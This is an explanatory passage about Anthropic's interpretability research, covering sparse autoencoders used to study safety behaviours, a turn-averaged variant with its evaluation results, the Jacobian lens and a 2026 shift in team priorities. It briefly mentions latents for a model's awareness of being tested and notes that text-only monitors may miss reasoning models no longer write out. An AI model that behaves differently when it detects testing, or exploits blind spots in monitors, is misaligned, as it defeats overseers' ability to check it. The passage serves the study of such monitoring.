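Anthropic has continued to use SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson wrote in *Circuits Updates* in June 2026 that SAEs had become "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" in its models. Researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the latents that were active, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use these latents as probes on other transcripts. Finding the relevant latents is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

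Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74 percent accuracy compared with 95 percent for the ordinary latents. Both comparisons were between SAEs, so they don't show whether a simpler method would do as well.

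Most of Anthropic's newer tools are not SAEs. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved its Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The interpretability team had developed SAEs for what was then its main aim, to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that the team's priorities had moved substantially over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

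Lindsey's reasons concern the needs of safety work more than the faults of any one method. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. Both reasons make methods that inspect activations more valuable, but SAEs will have to compete with probes, lenses and NLAs for that work.
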